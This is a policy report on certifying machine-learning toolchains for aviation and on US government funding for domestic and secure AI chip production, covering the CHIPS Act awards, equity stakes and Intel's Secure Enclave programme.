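Aviation has the most developed rules for trusting software tools. Engineers assign each piece of aircraft software a level from A, where a failure could be catastrophic, to E, where it has no effect on safety. DO-178C, the main software standard, sets the work required at each level, and a companion document from 2011, DO-330, covers the tools. DO-330 has five tool qualification levels, from TQL-1, the strictest, to TQL-5. A tool's level depends on the level of the software it is used for and on the harm a faulty tool could do.

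| Software level | Tool could insert an error | Tool could miss an error, and engineers use it to skip other work too | Tool could only miss an error |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | TQL-1 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| B | TQL-2 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 |
| C | TQL-3 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| D | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

At TQL-1 the tool's developer has to work about as rigorously as the developers of level A software. At TQL-5 the user mostly has to state what the tool should do and show that it does so. Engineers need to qualify a tool only if they use it to skip, shorten or automate a required step and do not check its output. Aircraft makers seldom qualify ordinary compilers because they test the compiled program instead. Qualification applies to a stated use on a particular project, whereas an Ada certificate was valid for any buyer.

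All of this assumes that engineers can say in advance what the software should do. With conventional software, they write requirements, trace each piece of code back to one of them, and test until they have exercised all the code. *Finding Common Ground for Airborne Machine Learning Certification* (Bezzecchi, Fabre and Cofer) explains why this process fails for a trained model. The model's behaviour comes from data, and engineers cannot trace individual weights to requirements. Coverage measurements are also uninformative, because every input exercises every neuron to some degree, so one test can score 100 percent.

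A qualified compiler would therefore show that the chip runs the model as trained, but not that the model is good. Qualifying the training framework would not show that either, because correct software can still produce a bad model from bad data.

EASA, the European Union's aviation safety regulator, separates the training of a machine learning model from its use. Under the guidance that Bezzecchi and colleagues describe, a company that wants credit for its training tools must qualify them, but EASA prefers that it rely on them as little as possible. The company freezes the trained model, tests it on independent data, documents every change made before the model reaches the aircraft, and shows that none of those changes made it worse. This arrangement is also better for a government buyer, because training software is enormous and changes constantly, while the path from a frozen model to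 one chip is short enough to check.

In at least one practical trial, Collins Aerospace, where Cofer works, built a small neural network that suggests efficient cruising altitudes to pilots. A wrong suggestion would have only minor consequences, so the function is level D. Collins gave the American regulator, the FAA, test results and descriptions of the network, its operating conditions, and its training data and process. The two agreed on evidence that would satisfy the existing rules. The approach is hard to extend to large language models because nobody can specify their operating conditions as precisely.

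### Standards still in draft

A joint committee of two standards bodies, the US-based SAE International and the European EUROCAE, has worked since 2019 on a machine-learning standard for aircraft and air traffic control, known as both ED-324 and ARP6983. In August 2025 the committee was working through about 1,800 comments from its first ballot and hoped to publish in June 2026, according to SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025). In October 2026 the committee's web page, EUROCAE's *WG-114*, still listed the standard as a draft, with a target of 31 December.

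The first edition will be narrow. The 2025 draft covered only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before use, and only functions up to level C. On the DO-330 scale, a compiler for a level C function would need TQL-3 if engineers did not check its output. The draft left out information security, which the committee has given to a separate group. It also treated graphics processors and other supporting hardware as "random hardware", which presumably means parts that fail by chance. A secure accelerator also has to withstand deliberate attempts to make it fail, so a government could not rely on this standard alone.

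EASA proposed its first AI regulations in November 2025 and closed the comment period in March 2026. AVweb's *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* reported in September that the agency had not yet responded to the comments. In June, EASA extended its guidance to reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards, and to more autonomous systems.

For the export step, a working group is writing SONNX, a safety profile of ONNX, meaning a restricted version of the standard with the ambiguities removed. In a 2026 talk, *W03.3 SONNX* (Jenn), Eric Jenn of the French research institute IRT Saint Exupéry said the profile is needed because a program that turns a model into something executable must preserve the model's meaning, and ONNX does not define that meaning precisely enough for certification. The group had initial results by then. Critical Software, a participating company, is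 writing mathematical definitions of individual operations so that a computer can check proofs about them. If the group succeeds, ONNX will have a definition for judging whether a test is correct, as the Ada validation suite had in the Ada standard.

American defence law has so far put more weight on security than on whether compilers translate code correctly. The defence policy law for fiscal year 2026 required the defence department to write cybersecurity and physical security requirements for the AI it buys, covering model weights and source code, and to build them into its contracting rules. These requirements could make it harder to steal a model or tamper with a compiler, but they would not show that an untouched compiler works properly. The Trusted Supplier scheme does not fill this gap, since it accredits companies that make chips and has no category for the software that runs on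 them.

### Public money for machine-learning tools

Governments fund research on checking AI systems. Britain's research agency ARIA committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, a programme on mathematical guarantees for AI behaviour. The European Union funded MLEAP, which studied how applicants could show that a model will handle new inputs and whether existing verification tools were adequate. Both are push funding for developing methods. A certified compiler also needs ongoing funding for people to maintain the tests, resolve disputes and check each new release.

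American proposals have the same emphasis. Kraprayoon (2025), in *Accelerating R&D for Critical AI Assurance and Security Technologies*, called for a research consortium under DARPA and the National Science Foundation, and for a fellowship with its own small grants at about $40 million a year. Kraprayoon thought agencies could start by moving 5 to 10 percent of their existing AI research money, and recommended advance market commitments where officials can define a clear technical milestone, such as a secure environment for large training runs. Advance market commitments would suit a qualified compiler quite well. The government could publish the test suite and tolerances, then promise to buy any compiler that passed on a named accelerator. Sabotage would remain a problem, because a company paid for passing known tests has no reason to look for tampering that those tests miss.

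The Ada figures give a rough idea of cost. The committee's $15 million a year in 1997 is about $30 million in today's money, and the test suite's share is less than $1 million. Both sums are small compared with the half a billion dollars it costs to design an advanced accelerator. But Ada already had a market of about $200 million a year in compilers and tools, and the committee meant its money to steer that market. A government-only accelerator would have no such market, so the navy's $79.7 million is the more sobering comparison.

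### Whether accreditation freezes software

Machine-learning software changes much faster than aircraft software, and developers worry that accreditation would leave government users on old versions. The worry has some basis. The department standardised Ada in 1983, and the next version came in 1995. ED-324 is still unpublished after seven years of work, and it leaves reinforcement learning to a later edition even though the developers of leading AI models already use that technique heavily.

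Dewar, who worked in the industry, argued that the Ada test suite took engineers away from improving speed and reliability, because vendors had to pass it before anything else. Dewar expected that with ten times as many tests, compilers would follow the standard more closely but might be worse overall. Dewar had a commercial interest in lighter testing, but also found the suite very useful and reran it whenever the compiler changed.

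The department's own remedy was to let a project use its chosen validated compiler for the project's whole life, with a new validation needed only if somebody modified the compiler. This is sensible for a missile, whose software may not change for years, but data centre operators need new versions to run new models. A toolchain that is never updated also keeps its security holes after attackers have learned about them.

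Accrediting less of the toolchain would help. Most of the computation in a large model consists of a few operations, such as multiplying matrices and adding the results, which change far more slowly than the compilers that arrange them. A test suite for those operations could run automatically on every release, as Dewar's did, with outside analysts witnessing one run a year. If a government approved five accelerators and each got a new toolchain every month, witnessing all 60 releases would take 9,000 to 21,000 hours a year at Ada's rates, or roughly five to ten full-time analysts. Witnessing one release a year for each accelerator would take 750 to 1,750 hours, less than one analyst's time. Machine-learning tests may well need more hours than Ada's did, because analysts have to judge whether small numerical differences matter.

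With annual witnessing, no outsider watches the other eleven releases each year, and an attacker could use any of them. The government could reduce the risk by having its own staff build each release from source code with a different supplier's compiler and compare the results. This requires source code that accelerator companies often keep secret, so a buyer would have to negotiate access before signing the contract.

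## CHIPS Act money for commercial factories and research

The defence department was the customer for Title III, the Trusted Foundry programme and Ada. The CHIPS Act of August 2022 works on a far larger scale and pays companies to build American factories for commercial customers. Congress gave the Commerce Department $39 billion for factories and $11 billion for research, and created a separate tax credit. One grant-funded factory in Arizona now makes Nvidia's accelerator chips, but they still have to go to Taiwan for packaging. Commerce has spent very little of the research money.

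### How a company gets paid

Commerce invited applications for chip factories in February 2023 and received 103. It signed non-binding terms with promising applicants, checked their plans and finances, and then negotiated final awards. Commerce announced the first final award in September 2024, more than two years after the Act passed, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026).

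A company with a grant spends its own money first. Commerce reimburses it in instalments as it reaches milestones, such as finishing a building, installing equipment or producing a minimum number of wafers. Each milestone has an expected date, which the company can miss without penalty, and a due date, after which it loses the instalment. Each project also has a final date, and if the company misses it, Commerce can demand that it return earlier payments. The arrangement shifts much of the risk of an unfinished factory from the government to the company. The milestones mainly cover construction and output, so a company can meet them without making its chips any harder to tamper with.

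GAO's *Information on Projects Funded to Strengthen U.S. Supply Chain* (2025) found that grants covered between 4.6 and 38.8 percent of a project's expected capital spending, with a median of 14.2 percent. Applicants had a reason to understate their expected profits, because a project that looks barely viable seems to need a bigger grant. Commerce therefore negotiated profit-sharing agreements for 27 of the first 40 projects. Under these agreements, a company that earns far more than it forecast must hand over part of the excess.

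Commerce can also make loans. Congress let it set aside up to $6 billion of the $39 billion to support as much as $75 billion in loans and guarantees, but only three companies have taken loans, totaling $6.8 billion.

Any eligible company that builds a chip factory can claim the tax credit for a share of its investment, without being selected by officials. Congress set the share at 25 percent in 2022 and raised it to 35 percent in July 2025. Construction must begin by 31 December 2026.

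For the $400 million secure packaging line from the discussion of Title III, the credit would be worth $140 million if the whole cost qualified. A grant at the median rate would add about $57 million, though officials take the expected credit into account and might offer less. The company would have to start construction within weeks, and it would still need customers and about $203 million in other funding.

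### What Commerce had paid by 2026

GAO's *Commerce Needs Plan to Meet CHIPS for America R&D Requirements* (August 2026) counted 49 projects at 24 companies. By April, Commerce had paid out $13.1 billion, about 42 percent of the $31.2 billion in grants it had awarded.

That percentage overstates how far along the factories are. Intel received $7.865 billion, mostly because Commerce dropped the company's remaining milestones in August 2025 in exchange for shares. Commerce then treated all six Intel projects as complete because the company had already spent enough on eligible costs. Excluding Intel, Commerce had paid $5.2 billion of about $23.3 billion, or 22 percent.

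The other companies have kept to their contracts. Eleven of them had completed 24 milestones, all by the due dates, and another 125 were in progress. Nine of those were past their expected dates but not their due dates. The due dates are fairly easy to meet, however, and Commerce can move them. It let one company finish two projects two years later than agreed so that the company could add a third project elsewhere.

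Commerce has recently spent more on materials than on chips. Seven of the nine projects it added between August 2025 and July 2026 are for mining, metals or magnets, and the other two are for power semiconductors, which control electric current. By July 2026, about $3.8 billion of the factory money remained for new awards.

### Which AI chips America makes

TSMC's first factory in Phoenix, Arizona, started volume production in late 2024 on a 4-nanometre process, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Marks TSMC's Fifth Arizona Expansion Phase* (2026). TSMC's CHIPS Act award is up to $6.6 billion in grants and up to $5 billion in loans for its first three Arizona factories.

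The factory's main AI product is Blackwell, the Nvidia accelerator family that preceded the company's newest, 3-nanometre chips. PC Gamer's *The first US-made Nvidia Blackwell wafer just came out of TSMC Arizona* reported that the factory produced the first American Blackwell wafer in October 2025, using a version of TSMC's process tailored to Nvidia. In July 2026 the factory made some of the first American chips for the GB300, a later Blackwell model, according to Saleem (2026), *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21*.

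Neither company seems to have published how many Blackwell wafers the plant makes. Nvidia said in August 2026 that the plant was making them "in volume", but gave no figure. A standard wafer has room for about 65 chips of 800 square millimetres. Each top Blackwell accelerator uses two large chips, according to I-Connect007, so a wafer yields at most 32 accelerators. The factory would make up to about 380,000 accelerators a year at 1,000 wafers a month, or up to about 3.8 million at 10,000 wafers a month.

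Accelerators also compete with other products for the factory's wafers. Mint's *‘No more wafers’* reports that AMD has shipped millions of server processors made in Arizona and that Apple expects more than 100 million chips from the plant in 2026. AMD's processors are not accelerators, but they matter for a secure data centre because they often run the servers that hold accelerators.

TSMC's Arizona factories are also behind its factories in Taiwan. The second Arizona factory, planned for 3-nanometre chips, should start volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to The Korea Times' *Trump to break ground on TSMC's Arizona expansion in US chipmaking push* (2026). Until then, buyers of Nvidia's newest accelerators will depend on factories abroad.

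Blackwell wafers made in Arizona need packaging before anyone can use them, and TSMC does all its advanced packaging in Asia. The wafers go to Taiwan, where workers join the processors to eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory. Most of that memory comes from South Korea, the main manufacturing base of SK Hynix and Samsung. Some of the finished parts go to Texas, where Wistron has opened a plant that puts them on server boards and Foxconn is building one for complete systems.

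The CHIPS Act also funds the missing steps, packaging and memory, but some of the plants are late. Amkor, an American packaging company, has a $407 million grant for a plant in Arizona, and moved the start of production from 2027 to 2028 when it changed sites. SK Hynix has a $458 million grant and a $500 million loan for its project in Indiana. Micron has the third-largest award, $6.4 billion, and has delayed its first New York memory factory from 2028 to late 2030. TSMC plans two packaging plants in Arizona.

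A Blackwell accelerator with chips made in Arizona is only partly domestic because the chips are packaged in Taiwan. A blockade of Taiwan would stop its production as surely as if the chips were made there, unless another company could package them. Sending the chips to Taiwan also gives an attacker a chance to swap or alter them at a site that the American government does not guard. The Commerce Department counted membership of the Trusted Foundry programme in an applicant's favour, but a company could win a grant without it.

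### How much the grants caused

TSMC announced its Arizona project in 2020 and broke ground in 2021, before Congress passed the Act, but the subsidy may still have mattered because companies could anticipate it. A 2026 National Bureau of Economic Research working paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, found that chip companies began hiring in expectation of government money as early as June 2021, when the Senate passed an earlier bill. TSMC later delayed its second factory by at least a year and gave uncertainty about the funding as one reason. A company negotiating a grant has an incentive to give that reason, but Samsung also delayed production while it waited for funding.

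Customer demand explains the timing of factories after the awards better than grant size does. Intel and TSMC had both signed agreements for billions of dollars. Intel won the largest grant but had too few customers, and it postponed its Ohio factory from 2026 to 2030, citing its business needs and the market. TSMC moved its second Arizona factory forward from 2028 to 2027 because customers wanted AI chips.

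TSMC has also expanded its planned investment in America to $265 billion, which it attributes to strong demand from American customers. Commerce's $6.6 billion in grants equals 2.5 percent of that total. Focal News' *TSMC Breaks Ground on Fifth Phoenix Fab as Trump Inflates Investment Figure* (2026) reports that Trump put the planned investment at $365 billion on 4 December 2026, but TSMC confirmed $265 billion.

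Hindustan Times' *Trump touts his tariffs at TSMC Arizona expansion* reports that Trump credits his tariffs, which exempt companies that build in America, for the investment. The pressure probably had some effect. After Trump said in March 2025 that he would renegotiate the awards, TSMC and Micron announced larger investments, which took the government's share below the 4 percent that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick considered appropriate. But demand for AI chips was also rising, and companies can later scale back the investments they announce. Nobody can yet separate the effect of tariffs from that of demand.

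The tax credit probably affects new projects more than the grants do. TSMC is considering a $22.6 billion factory in Brazos County, Texas. If the whole cost qualified and construction began in time, the 35 percent credit would be worth $7.9 billion, more than all of TSMC's grants. The credit can also offset much of the extra cost of producing in America, which the National Academies committee put at 20 to 30 percent. If an American wafer costs 25 percent more than a Taiwanese one, and buildings and machines account for half of the American wafer's cost, the credit on that half reduces the gap to about 3 percent.

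TSMC has told Texas officials that a local property tax cut would decide whether it builds there. That may be a bargaining position, but it is consistent with subsidies influencing where a company builds more than whether it builds. The prospect of federal money probably helped bring TSMC's first factories to Arizona, while AI demand and the tax credit account for most of the growth since. *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026) reports that the first factory was contributing to TSMC's profits by July 2026. The factory therefore has a better chance of staying open after its subsidy ends than the gallium arsenide wafer plants that Title III supported, whose customers could buy more cheaply abroad.

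### The research money

The law directed Commerce to use the $11 billion to set up a National Semiconductor Technology Center, a packaging programme and a measurement research programme at NIST. It also allowed up to three manufacturing institutes. By mid-2026 Commerce had cancelled awards worth $7.8 billion and spent $506.8 million, about 5 percent of the appropriation.

The largest cancellation was a $7.4 billion award to Natcast, a non-profit that was to run the technology centre as a consortium, much like Sematech. Natcast had signed up 200 companies and universities and chosen a New York organisation to run an $825 million laboratory for extreme ultraviolet lithography, the printing technique used to make the newest chips. In August 2025 Commerce declared the award void, saying that the department had set up Natcast in breach of a law that bars agencies from creating corporations without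 permission from Congress. The Justice Department had earlier approved the arrangement and then changed its mind. Natcast laid off its entire staff. Commerce recovered most of the money it had paid out but lost $64.1 million in closing costs.

In December 2025 Commerce also ended a $285 million award for an institute that would have built computer models of chip factories. Officials said it did not match the administration's priorities.

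The packaging programme matters most for accelerators because wafers made in Arizona are sent to Taiwan for packaging. In January 2025 Commerce awarded $100 million each to Absolics, Applied Materials and Arizona State University. It then stopped paying one recipient, which kept working for months before stopping in February 2026. Commerce terminated another award before paying anything, and as of July 2026 officials had not decided what to do with the other two.

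Commerce published a new charter for the technology centre in April 2026 and now plans to run it directly. GAO found that the charter repeated the law's requirements without explaining how Commerce would meet them. The defence department is supposed to help establish the centre, but Commerce had not contacted it about this by May. GAO estimated that Commerce lost at least two years of planning time because of the changes. Commerce agreed to write a detailed plan.

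The delay also affects security, because one of the four technical subjects that Congress set for the centre is measurement for security and supply chain verification, which a buyer needs to check chips from an unguarded factory. NIST's own research has continued, with 64 projects under way. One of them, on three-dimensional imaging of structures beneath a chip's surface, could help to detect tampering as well as manufacturing faults.

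### Direct deals and the July letters

Since September 2025 Commerce has offered research money directly to companies, and may ask for shares, royalties or patent licences in return. It gave $500 million to SandboxAQ, which uses AI to search for new chipmaking materials, $250 million to I-Pulse for chips that survive harsh conditions, and $150 million to xLight for a new lithography light source. In May 2026 it signed letters of intent worth $2.013 billion with nine quantum computing companies and foundries. In October it promised up to $389 million to four companies working on power semiconductors, according to Evertiq's *US to provide up to $389 million in CHIPS awards* (2026).

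The awards closest to AI accelerators came on 29 July 2026, when the Commerce Department signed letters of intent with seven companies for up to $874 million. NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Letters of Intent With 7 Companies* lists the companies.

| Company | Up to | What the money is for |
|---|---|---|
| GlobalFoundries | $300 million | Optical connections placed beside AI processors |
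| Kepler | $245 million | A new type of fast memory for AI |
| Multibeam | $140 million | Advanced packaging that stacks and wires chips together |
| Extropic | $75 million | Processors that use natural heat fluctuations to solve certain problems |
| Thintronics | $50 million | Insulating materials for wiring and packaging |
| OBSIDIA | $34 million | Detection of counterfeit and malicious parts |
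| Aeluma | $30 million | Materials for the lasers and light detectors that link AI chips |

A letter of intent is not a contract, and Commerce still has to check each company and approve a final award. Atom Computing, one of the quantum companies, went from a letter in May to a final award of up to $100 million in November, according to The Vanguard USA's *Commerce Finalizes $100M CHIPS Award to Atom Computing* (2026). At that pace, the July companies would get final awards in early 2027.

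Only OBSIDIA's award is aimed mainly at security, and it accounts for about 4 percent of the total. The company wants to identify counterfeit and malicious parts without damaging them, and to trace where a chip came from. Science Times' *Holiday Hardware Boom Fuels Counterfeit Chip Surge* (2025), a rather promotional article, describes the technology as a "fingerprint". Chips from the same factory differ slightly, so a later buyer could presumably compare a chip with the fingerprint recorded at the factory to check that it is the same one.

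Comparing a scan of each chip's fingerprint with its record would help check the Arizona accelerators that go abroad for packaging. The scan does not damage chips, so it could cover every one, whereas inspectors who take chips apart can check only a sample. But it would not expose a hidden circuit that the designer included, because the chip would match its record.

When few chips are counterfeit, even an accurate scanner can produce mostly false alarms. Suppose a buyer scans 100,000 chips, of which 100 are counterfeit, and the scanner catches 99 percent of the counterfeits but flags 1 percent of the genuine chips. It would flag 99 counterfeits and 999 genuine chips, so more than nine in ten alarms would be false. The July announcement does not set an accuracy target for OBSIDIA, but a final award could include one as a milestone.

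### The Microelectronics Commons

The CHIPS Act gave the defence department $2 billion of its own, which the department spends through the Microelectronics Commons. This is a network of eight regional hubs that help universities and companies turn laboratory designs into prototypes. The department chose the hubs in September 2023 and gave them $238 million to start. In 2024 it announced $269 million for 33 projects.

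AI hardware is one of the network's six subjects, along with secure computing for devices in the field. Stanford University leads the AI hardware hub, which received $15.3 million, the smallest of the eight starting awards. This is about 3 percent of the half a billion dollars a company needs to design an advanced accelerator. The hub can pay for experiments with new memory or low-power circuits, which could be useful in a drone, but not for a rival to Nvidia's chips. No accelerator from the hubs appears to have gone into production. A working prototype would still give the defence department something to order, which most of the Commerce research money has not done.

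### Should the government take shares?

Commerce did not consider taking shares in companies when it made its first 40 factory awards. It now asks for a minority stake, without control, in each company that receives money under the new research letters. Supporters argue that taxpayers who share the risk should also share the gains. The government's Intel shares, worth $8.9 billion when it acquired them, were worth about $44.6 billion in July 2026. That gain comes from one company in a booming market, so it is weak evidence of what start-ups like OBSIDIA will return.

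Shares may also give the government some influence over a company's decisions. The Intel agreement lets the government buy more shares cheaply if Intel gives up majority ownership of its foundry business. But the government could restrict a sale by contract without owning shares, and a minority stake does not by itself entitle it to inspect a factory or reserve the factory's output.

Taking equity in return for a grant can also cancel out the subsidy. USA Rare Earth, which is building a mine and magnet plants, gave Commerce shares worth $277 million for a $277 million grant. A company that could sell the same shares to private investors at that price would gain nothing from such a deal to offset higher American costs. Equity deals are therefore most attractive to companies that cannot raise money elsewhere. Some of these are promising companies that investors have overlooked, but others have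 poor prospects, and officials have to tell them apart.

*Commerce Department quietly announces 7 new equity stakes in private companies* (Nazzaro, 2026) reports that Todd Young, a Republican senator who drafted the basis of the CHIPS Act, said the law was never meant to have the government take a major stake in a company. A Los Angeles Times commentary, *How a thuggish White House and feckless board led Intel to give* (2026), adds that the government may lack the expertise to pick winners, and that a stake in one company puts its rivals at a disadvantage. The second point is particularly relevant to security, because if Commerce owns part of OBSIDIA, the government has a financial reason to prefer OBSIDIA's scanner to a better one.

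Critics also worry about corruption. In September 2026 Commerce paid $35 million to Vulcan Elements, a magnet maker that had agreed to give it shares. The agreement required Vulcan to spend $50 million on equipment before the payment, but the company had spent about $42 million, and Commerce waived the difference. An investment firm in which Donald Trump Jr. is a partner owns part of Vulcan, according to IBTimes UK's *Trump Administration Reportedly Paid Trump Jr.-Linked Startup $35M* (2026), which cites a ProPublica investigation. The firm denied any part in the waiver. Vulcan said it had found cheaper machines and would make twice as much as planned. If so, the waiver was reasonable, since the government should not punish a company for saving money. But the public cannot easily check, because Commerce treats the terms of most of its equity agreements as confidential.

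Profit-sharing agreements give taxpayers part of the gain without making the government a shareholder. They do not pay out if a company's value rises but its profits stay low, as often happens with start-ups. They seem the better choice for a factory with predictable sales, but Commerce has removed them from two projects since 2025 and loosened or recalculated the terms of a third.

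## The Secure Enclave award to Intel

Through the Secure Enclave programme, the US government pays Intel to make leading-edge chips for the armed forces and intelligence agencies under guarded conditions, which CHIPS Act factory subsidies do not otherwise require. This makes it the closest existing case to a subsidy for secure AI accelerators. The name refers to guarded production, although chip designers use "secure enclave" for a walled-off part of a processor that holds keys and other secrets. Nothing public suggests that the award pays for tamper resistance or remote attestation in the chips themselves.

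### RAMP-C and SHIP

Accredited suppliers offer nothing newer than 12 nanometres, so the defence department looked for a newer process in commercial factories. In autumn 2021 it hired Intel for the Rapid Assured Microelectronics Prototypes – Commercial (RAMP-C) programme, which gave companies early access to Intel's 18A process. According to Albon (2024), in *Pentagon to oversee $3 billion effort to strengthen microchip supply*, the department wanted to show that it could use the newest technology securely without a closed, guarded factory.

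Intel was still developing 18A at the time. A company that designs a chip with an unfinished process design kit may have to redo the work when the design rules change, so few companies would do it at their own expense. RAMP-C covered the cost. Tom's Hardware's *Intel closes out RAMP-C production pilot that paid Nvidia and others* reports that in February 2024 Stu Pann, then head of Intel's foundry business, said IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia were all running test chips with this funding. In return, Intel learned how possible customers rated 18A on power, performance, area and cost.

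| Company | When it joined | Its part in RAMP-C |
|---|---|---|
| IBM, Microsoft, Nvidia | First two phases | Ran test chips on 18A at the programme's expense |
| Qualcomm | First two phases | Took part as a possible commercial customer |
| Boeing, Northrop Grumman | July 2023 | Signed up to design test chips in preparation for products |
| Trusted Semiconductor Solutions, Reliable MicroSystems | January 2025 | Joined the third phase, which covered defence prototypes |

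A test chip carries sample circuits for engineers to measure, whereas a prototype is an early version of a product. The department hoped to have 18A prototypes in 2025. When Intel completed RAMP-C in July 2026, it did not say which companies had designed the defence prototypes, how many there were or what they do, so outsiders cannot tell whether any was an AI chip.

RAMP-C does not seem to have won Intel much commercial business. Nvidia agreed in September 2025 to buy $5 billion of Intel's stock, but did not commit to having Intel make its chips. Tom's Hardware noted that Intel named no customers gained through the programme, though defence customers may have reasons to stay anonymous.

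The other forerunner, State-of-the-Art Heterogeneous Integrated Packaging (SHIP), covered packaging. Intel won the program's second phase in 2020, which gave the government access to the company's packaging lines in Arizona and Oregon. Intel delivered the first prototypes in 2023, each with several chips in one package, according to Intel (2024). A weapons designer can use this method to put a small custom chip beside standard commercial ones instead of paying to design the whole system from scratch.

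### Who paid

Under the original plan for Secure Enclave, the defence department would contribute $2.5 billion of the $3.5 billion total and Commerce would pay the rest. The defence department withdrew its share in February 2024. Congress then required Commerce, in that year's spending law, to set aside the full $3.5 billion from its $39 billion for factories. Fortune (2024) reported that the two departments had argued over responsibility for the programme, and that Commerce handled the award outside its standard process.

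On 16 September 2024 the government announced that Intel would get up to $3 billion. The defence department wants the chips and manages the programme with Commerce, which provides the money. The defence department knew Commerce had $39 billion available, so its decision to withdraw its own funding doesn't prove that it wanted the chips less. But having avoided paying to set up the production line, it may also be reluctant to pay for its upkeep.

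Setting aside the $3.5 billion also affected other recipients, because it took 9 percent of the money for commercial factories. Commerce finalised Intel's separate commercial grant in November 2024 at $7.86 billion, down from a proposed $8.5 billion. Tom's Hardware attributes the reduction to Secure Enclave.

### What the money is meant to buy

Albon describes the goal as an end-to-end production capability that meets the military's requirements for advanced chips. The money goes into improving commercial factories. Before the award, Tom's Hardware reported in *Intel cleared to get $3.5 billion to make advanced chips for Pentagon* that the work would span several factories and states, including a site in Arizona. It later described a production flow that covers design, manufacture and packaging. Intel therefore appears to be adding security procedures to production lines that also serve other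 customers, as IBM did under the Trusted Foundry programme, though neither Intel nor the department has explained the arrangement in any detail.

Most other details of the award are secret. The government does not appear to have published the milestones, the security standard, the customers, the number of wafers or the price that a defence contractor would pay. GAO left Secure Enclave out of its August 2026 review of the CHIPS Act, noting only that Congress had provided $3.5 billion for it. GAO therefore counted completed milestones at other companies but not for Secure Enclave, the only CHIPS Act factory programme whose main purpose is security.

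Some of this secrecy is sensible, because an enemy could use a list of customers and factory sites to choose targets. It is harder to see the harm in publishing how much of the money Intel has earned and whether it is on schedule. Investors can work out how much of the award Intel has earned from its accounts, because of how the government changed the deal in 2025.

### From grant to shares

On 22 August 2025 Intel agreed to issue 433.3 million shares to the Commerce Department in return for $8.87 billion that the government had already promised it (Intel, *Form 8-K*, 2025). The money came in two parts.

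| Money | Amount | Shares | Price per share | When the government gets the shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remaining commercial grant | $5,695 million | 274.6 million | $20.74 | When Intel receives the money |
| Secure Enclave | $3,174.8 million | 158.7 million | $20.00 | In stages, as Intel receives payments under the programme |

The government's shares came to 9.9 percent of Intel, at an average price of $20.47, which was below the market price. Nvidia paid $23.28 a share in a deal a month later. The Secure Enclave sum is larger than the "up to $3 billion" of the year before, and Intel did not explain the difference in the filing.

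Commerce released Intel from its obligations under the commercial grant as far as the law allowed, but kept those under Secure Enclave. Intel still has to meet the programme's conditions to get each payment, and it publicly promised to keep delivering. A grant would have helped to pay for the guarded production, but Intel now has to hand over a share for every $20 it receives. It warned investors that the grants would no longer lower its operating costs.

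The 158.7 million Secure Enclave shares were placed in escrow, where a third party holds them until the payments arrive. According to Intel's *Form 10-Q* (2026), 143 million were still there on 27 June 2026, so about 16 million had been released. At $20 a share, this means Intel had received roughly $315 million, a tenth of the total, in the ten months since the deal. About $140 million of that came in the last three months, and at that rate the remaining payments would take another five years. A slow start is normal for a factory project, and payments may speed up once defence companies order in volume, but the programme still appears to be in its early stages.

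### A poor incentive to deliver

If Intel has not received all of the payments when the payment period ends, the agreement gives the government half of the shares left in escrow at no cost, and Intel cancels the other half. This applies whatever the reason for the missing payments.

Suppose two shares remain. Intel gets $40 and gives up both shares if it completes the work, but gets nothing and gives up one share if it doesn't. Intel's other shareholders do better if it completes the work when the share price is below $40, but above $40 they do better if it doesn't, even before counting the cost of the work. At Intel's closing price of $57.45 on 18 November 2026, completing the work costs them $74.90 and failing to complete it costs them $57.45.

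Intel still has other reasons to carry out the programme. The contract binds it, it needs the cash, and it would be foolish to disappoint a government that owns part of the company. The government also gains from the completed work and so has good reason to press for it. But the parties presumably did not intend an incentive that weakens as the company recovers. The incentive from a plain grant paid on the same milestones would not weaken in this way.

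Intel has promised to sell the escrowed shares at $20 each, and its share price has risen far above that. As a result, it recorded a non-cash loss of $13.6 billion on those shares in the first half of 2026, more than four times the total it will receive from Secure Enclave.

The escrow also means the government owns less of Intel than many reports suggest. The Vanguard USA's *Intel stock falls nearly 29%, US stake loses $12 billion* (2026) valued the stake at $28.5 billion on 30 October by counting all 433.3 million shares. Excluding the shares still in escrow in June leaves about 290 million, worth $19.1 billion at the same price. Those 290 million shares made up less than 6 percent of the company at midyear, and Intel has since sold another $23 billion of stock.

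The government's shares give it little say over the secure production line. It has no seat on the board, and it must vote as the board recommends except on a few matters, such as a proposal to end Intel's relationship with the government. Its strongest protection is its warrants, which are rights to buy another 240.5 million shares at $20 each. It can use them only if Intel's ownership of its foundry business falls below 51 percent within five years. At November's share price, using them would gain the government about $9 billion at the expense of the other shareholders, so they should discourage Intel from selling control of its factories. The warrants would not stop Intel from closing a line or abandoning a new process.

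Intel told investors that a court or a later Congress might declare the deal void, and that the Secure Enclave payments depend on appropriations.

### What comes off the 18A line

Intel makes its own PC processors on 18A in high volume. Its chief executive, Lip-Bu Tan, said on 18 November 2026 that about 70 percent of 18A chips now work, compared with "horrible" yields when he took over in March 2025 (ABC Money, *Intel Lands First External Customer for Its 18A Chips*, 2026). In October, Hsiao (2026) reported in *Intel slashes 18A costs by 40% as foundry posts US$1.9 billion loss* that production costs had fallen by 40 percent.

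Yield depends heavily on the size of the chip. If Tan's figure of 70 percent applies to a PC chip of about 100 square millimetres, an accelerator chip of 800 square millimetres is like eight such chips that must all be free of faults, and the chance of that is 0.7 to the power of eight, or about 6 percent. Designers include spare circuits and switch off faulty sections, so the real yield would be much higher, but a large accelerator would still be expensive to make on 18A today. Building it from eight small chips, tested before they go into one package, would waste only 30 percent of the silicon. The packaging work under SHIP may therefore matter as much to a secure accelerator as 18A does.

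Tan also announced the first outside customer for 18A, which Intel has not named. *Intel signs its first outside 18A customer* (Stan, 2026) reports that the customer will use 18A-P, an improved version of the process that entered trial production in June. On the same day, Intel named Microsoft as a customer for its advanced packaging. Trade reports since October 2025 have claimed that Intel will also make Microsoft's Maia 2 AI chip on 18A or 18A-P, which Intel has neither confirmed nor denied. If this is true, an American factory owned by an American company would be making a large AI accelerator, although for Microsoft's data centres and not necessarily under guard.

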